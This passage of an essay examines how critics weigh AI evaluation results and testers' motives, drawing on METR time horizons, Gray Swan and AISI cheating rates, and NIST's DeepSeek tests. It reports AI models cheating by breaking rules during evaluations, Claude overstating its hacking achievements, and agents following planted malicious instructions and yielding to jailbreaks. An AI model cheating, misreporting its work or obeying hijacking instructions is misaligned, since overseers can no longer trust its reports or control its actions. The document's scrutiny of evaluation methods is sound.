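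Reported rates of cheating also depend on how much of it is detected. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) counts an action as cheating if it goes outside the permitted scope or breaks an explicit rule. An AI monitor reads the record of each run and may miss some cases, so the institute treats its rates as lower bounds. NIST, the American standards institute, similarly warns that its cheating figures reflect what its tool detected and aren't an absolute claim about any model.

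Chance limits what the rankings can show. Faisal puts Claude Opus 5.5's cheating rate at 4.1 per cent, with an interval from 1.2 to 7.8. That interval makes it hard to say much about the gap between Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.2 Astra, but both cheated far less than Gemini 3.8 Flash, whose rate was 62.8 per cent. A supporter of Google who blames Gemini's result on random error would be wrong, but could reasonably ask to see the scenarios.

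He would not get to see them all, because Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they don't end up in models' training data. This also makes the test harder to check. The company publishes results for each model and environment, which helps, but an outsider still can't judge whether a borderline case was cheating. Letting a rival tester or a critic label a random sample of runs would show how often they disagree with the company's labels, without releasing the scenarios to everyone.

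Faisal reports that Gray Swan also sells private evaluations to AI developers, though it pays for the public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest. One critic could suspect it of flattering those developers, and another of exaggerating dangers to sell more tests. These suspicions imply different errors, so a critic should say which he means. There is a little evidence against the first. Gray Swan is working with Nvidia on new benchmarks, yet an Nvidia model did very badly on its test of whether hidden instructions can hijack an agent.

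### A critic of the method

In November 2026, the writer Ramez Naam published *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, one of the more forceful attacks on the use of METR's results. He compares forecasts with figures that OpenAI and Google have released about AI use inside their own companies. He concludes that, at an 80 per cent success rate, METR-style estimates are 33 times OpenAI's internal time horizon and 41 times Google's. He argues that real work is much messier than tasks a program can mark.

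Naam's numbers also depend on choices. The estimates he criticises come from converting an index of general capability, made by the research group Epoch AI, into a time horizon, rather than from direct measurements by METR. He gets ratios of 33 and 41 when he matches the estimates to the same models. When he instead uses a reconstruction of the best horizon available on 1 September, 26.7 hours, the ratios rise to 133 and 177, which puts the internal horizons at only about 12 and 9 minutes.

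One objection Naam replies to is that some real tasks are impossible. This objection could matter a lot. Suppose nobody can complete 15 per cent of the requests inside a company, because the data are missing or the instructions contradict each other. To succeed at 80 per cent of all requests, a model must then succeed at 0.80 / 0.85 = 94 per cent of the possible ones. On METR's curve with a β of 0.6 and a 50 per cent horizon of 27 hours, that reduces the length of task it can manage at that overall success rate from 5.4 hours to about 1.1. The model is no worse than before, but impossible requests are part of real work, and a company deciding how many people to hire should care about them.

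The testers' own results support Naam's basic complaint. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff found none of the evaluations useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed these more open-ended tests and said the results didn't surprise him. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's index, met Epoch's standard for its own employees.

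The rapid progress on software is still real. Kinniment and colleagues found that models usually match or beat the skilled people in the study on coding and optimisation, and are improving on tasks that are hard to score. Kwa and colleagues had found in 2025 that models did worse on messier tasks than on tidier ones of the same length, but were improving at a similar rate on both. The dispute is mostly about how far a result on one kind of task applies to another, which more tests can settle.

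Some of METR's admirers draw stronger conclusions from its results than METR does. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes social media posts that use the graph to suggest AI may soon replace a large share of office workers. METR says that even an eight-hour time horizon wouldn't mean AI could automate all jobs, because most jobs involve other people, background knowledge and goals that no program can score.

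Naam separates method from motive, calling the people at METR competent and honest and saying they have often been right. He also does well on the reversed-result test. He relies on companies' internal data when it supports his case, but he also demands that Anthropic publish its own data, which might not support it. By his account, Anthropic made METR remove the most compelling evidence from a report on how much AI was speeding up the company's research. A critic who only wanted to show that progress was slow would have had little reason to ask for that evidence.

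### Fear-mongering, marketing and self-interest

Other critics begin by questioning motives. In October 2025 David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser at the time, wrote on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means bending rules to suit the companies they are meant to control. Sacks was responding to an essay in which Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark described his fears about AI.

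A month later Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said much the same about Anthropic's report that Chinese state-backed hackers had used its model Claude to attack about thirty organisations. After an American senator reacted to the report with alarm, LeCun told him that people who wanted regulatory capture were scaring everyone with "dubious studies" so that open models, whose parameters anyone can download, would be "regulated out of existence".

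The charge has some basis. Anthropic had publicly backed a California law on AI safety that year, and it sells closed models, so rules that burdened open ones could hurt its competitors. Readers can check these facts, and they are a reason to expect Anthropic to raise alarms somewhat more often than the truth warrants. But they don't show that the hackers used some other tool or none. Anyone could also have objected, without guessing at the company's intentions, that its report gave few of the technical details outside security experts would need to confirm the attack. LeCun had an interest too, since Meta had released open models of its own.

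The report included an admission that Claude had often overstated what it had achieved and sometimes claimed to have found passwords that didn't work. A critic who quotes this to show that AI hackers are overrated, but dismisses the rest of the report as propaganda, needs to explain why he trusts this part. He could answer that a company is unlikely to invent faults in its own product.

Critics have a different suspicion about capability results, that they are advertising. In their 2025 book *The AI Con*, the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna treat predictions of doom and promises of abundance as two forms of the same hype. A company does have an obvious reason to publicise a score of 99.9 per cent rather than one of 62.7. The argument is weaker against METR, which has no model to sell and publishes the tasks on which models do badly. But METR depends on AI companies for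 access to models and free use of them, and has run joint projects with several. METR disclosed at the top of its summary of the GPT-5.6 Sol tests that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the summary before publication.

Other people distrust companies' reassurances. In October 2025, OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, said the company had mitigated ChatGPT's serious mental health risks and would relax some restrictions for adults. Steven Adler, who had led product safety work at OpenAI, replied in *The New York Times* that the company should prove its claim because people deserved more than its word.

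Would Adler have demanded as much proof if OpenAI had announced that the problem was getting worse? Perhaps not, but he would have had a good reason. Suppose a reader thinks a product is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. He expects the company to call it safe with probability 0.95 if it is and 0.6 if it isn't. Reassurance then raises his confidence that it is safe only to

0.95 / (0.95 + 0.6) = 61 per cent,

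while a warning lowers it to

0.05 / (0.05 + 0.4) = 11 per cent.

Adler gives bad news more weight because the company had less reason to make it up, just as people might learn more from a Democratic governor's criticism of Covid-19 models than from a Republican's. He also asked for regular figures on users' mental health, which could have proved him wrong because they might have shown an improvement.

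The same reasoning supports Sacks only if Anthropic gains more than it loses by alarming people, and people disagree about whether it does. Frightening results may bring a company influence and make its models sound powerful, but they may also put off customers and invite lawsuits. A critic who discounts a company's warnings as a bid for regulation and its reassurances as salesmanship will not believe anything it reports. To be fair, he should say in advance which results the company would be tempted to exaggerate and what outside evidence would persuade him that it hadn't.

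### The evaluation of DeepSeek

Governments can have interests in a test result too. At the end of September 2025, a centre at NIST published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. When testers used a common jailbreaking technique, a way of wording requests to get around a model's safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models tested. Agents built on that model were, on average, 12 times as likely as the American ones to follow malicious instructions planted in their work.

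Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department includes NIST, said the evaluation showed that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". In a blog post, Eric Hartford, who develops open models, accused NIST of turning open science into a security scare.

There is a fairly good case that national rivalry played a part in NIST's evaluation of DeepSeek. The Trump administration's plan for AI had told the centre to study Chinese models, and Lutnick, the minister in charge, used the results to promote American ones. That motive explains why NIST tested DeepSeek and why Lutnick spoke as he did, but it doesn't explain the gap between 8 and 94 per cent of requests. To dispute that gap, a critic needs an objection to the method. He might ask whether the testers tried equally hard to jailbreak each model, or whether it is fair to compare an open model with a closed one when anyone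 can strip the safeguards from the open one.

Lutnick's conclusion also goes beyond the percentages. The 94% and 8% figures are factual claims that another tester could check. But whether a model is "dangerous" depends on what someone wants to use it for, and "foreign" includes French and Canadian models that NIST didn't test.

The reversed-result test is awkward for both sides here. Suppose a Chinese government laboratory had used the same method and found that American models complied with 94 per cent of malicious requests and DeepSeek's with 8 per cent. Americans who quoted NIST's figures would probably want to see the prompts before believing the result, and some who dismissed NIST's figures would probably share it. Either side would be right to ask for the prompts. DeepSeek's models are free to download, so a sceptic with enough computing power could test them with their own requests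 instead of arguing about which government to trust.

### How far the comparison goes

None of the surveys in which people sorted claims into fact and opinion included an AI test score, so applying their results to AI evaluations is an analogy. Surveys about AI companies' general conduct don't show how people would classify such a score either. Pew, for example, reported in April 2025 that 59 per cent of American adults had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly, but a person can distrust a company's conduct and still believe an independent test of its product.

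The analogy is strongest where results depend on assumptions that few readers see. Someone who hears "27 hours" knows as little about the contractors who set the human times as someone who heard "510,000 deaths" knew about the fatality ratio. A critic can also accuse the people who produced either number of wanting that result.

In other ways AI evaluations are easier to check. ErnestScribbler could redo METR's analysis because METR publishes its code and much of its data, whereas nobody could rerun the spring of 2020 without a lockdown. METR also corrected a mistake in its calculations in March 2026. Private tasks and withdrawn models limit this kind of checking but seldom prevent it. Forecasts about AI can also be tested within months. In January 2026, Cotra's median guess for the longest time horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours. By March she thought her forecasts for software were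 far too cautious, but November's figure of up to 27 hours was close to her first guess. METR did, however, measure that figure on new tasks.

AI companies also have different interests from climate modellers, because they often publish the first test results for products they sell. It is therefore more reasonable to be suspicious of a company's scores than of a university's climate projection, at least until someone independent repeats the test.

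Party loyalty is also a poorer guide to who will reject which claims. Sacks worked for Trump and LeCun often criticised him, yet they made nearly the same accusation against Anthropic. A steep rise in time horizons can please both an investor who expects profits and a campaigner for a ban on advanced AI who can use it as a warning. Researchers who sorted people only by party might miss most of the motivated reasoning. They would do better to ask people beforehand whether they hope AI progress is fast or slow, and whether they want more regulation.

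An experiment could show most participants the same result, such as a 27-hour time horizon, and randomly credit it to the company that made the model, an independent tester or a government. The figure would be described to some people as a measurement, to others as a statistical model's estimate, and to others as an expert's judgement. A further group would see a much shorter horizon from the same method. As in Graham and Yair's experiments, participants should first be able to say whether they think the figure is accurate and whether they welcome it. They should then say whether evidence could show it to be wrong.

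The researchers should also record how far people change their own estimates, since people who rate a study poorly may still learn from it. They would need roughly 1,600 people in each of two groups to detect a difference of 5 percentage points between them, when about half of each group calls the figure an opinion. If the label depended on the source but not on whether people welcomed the result, they would be judging the tester. If it depended mainly on whether they had hoped for a long or a short horizon, the pattern Pew found with Obama's birthplace would extend to AI test scores.
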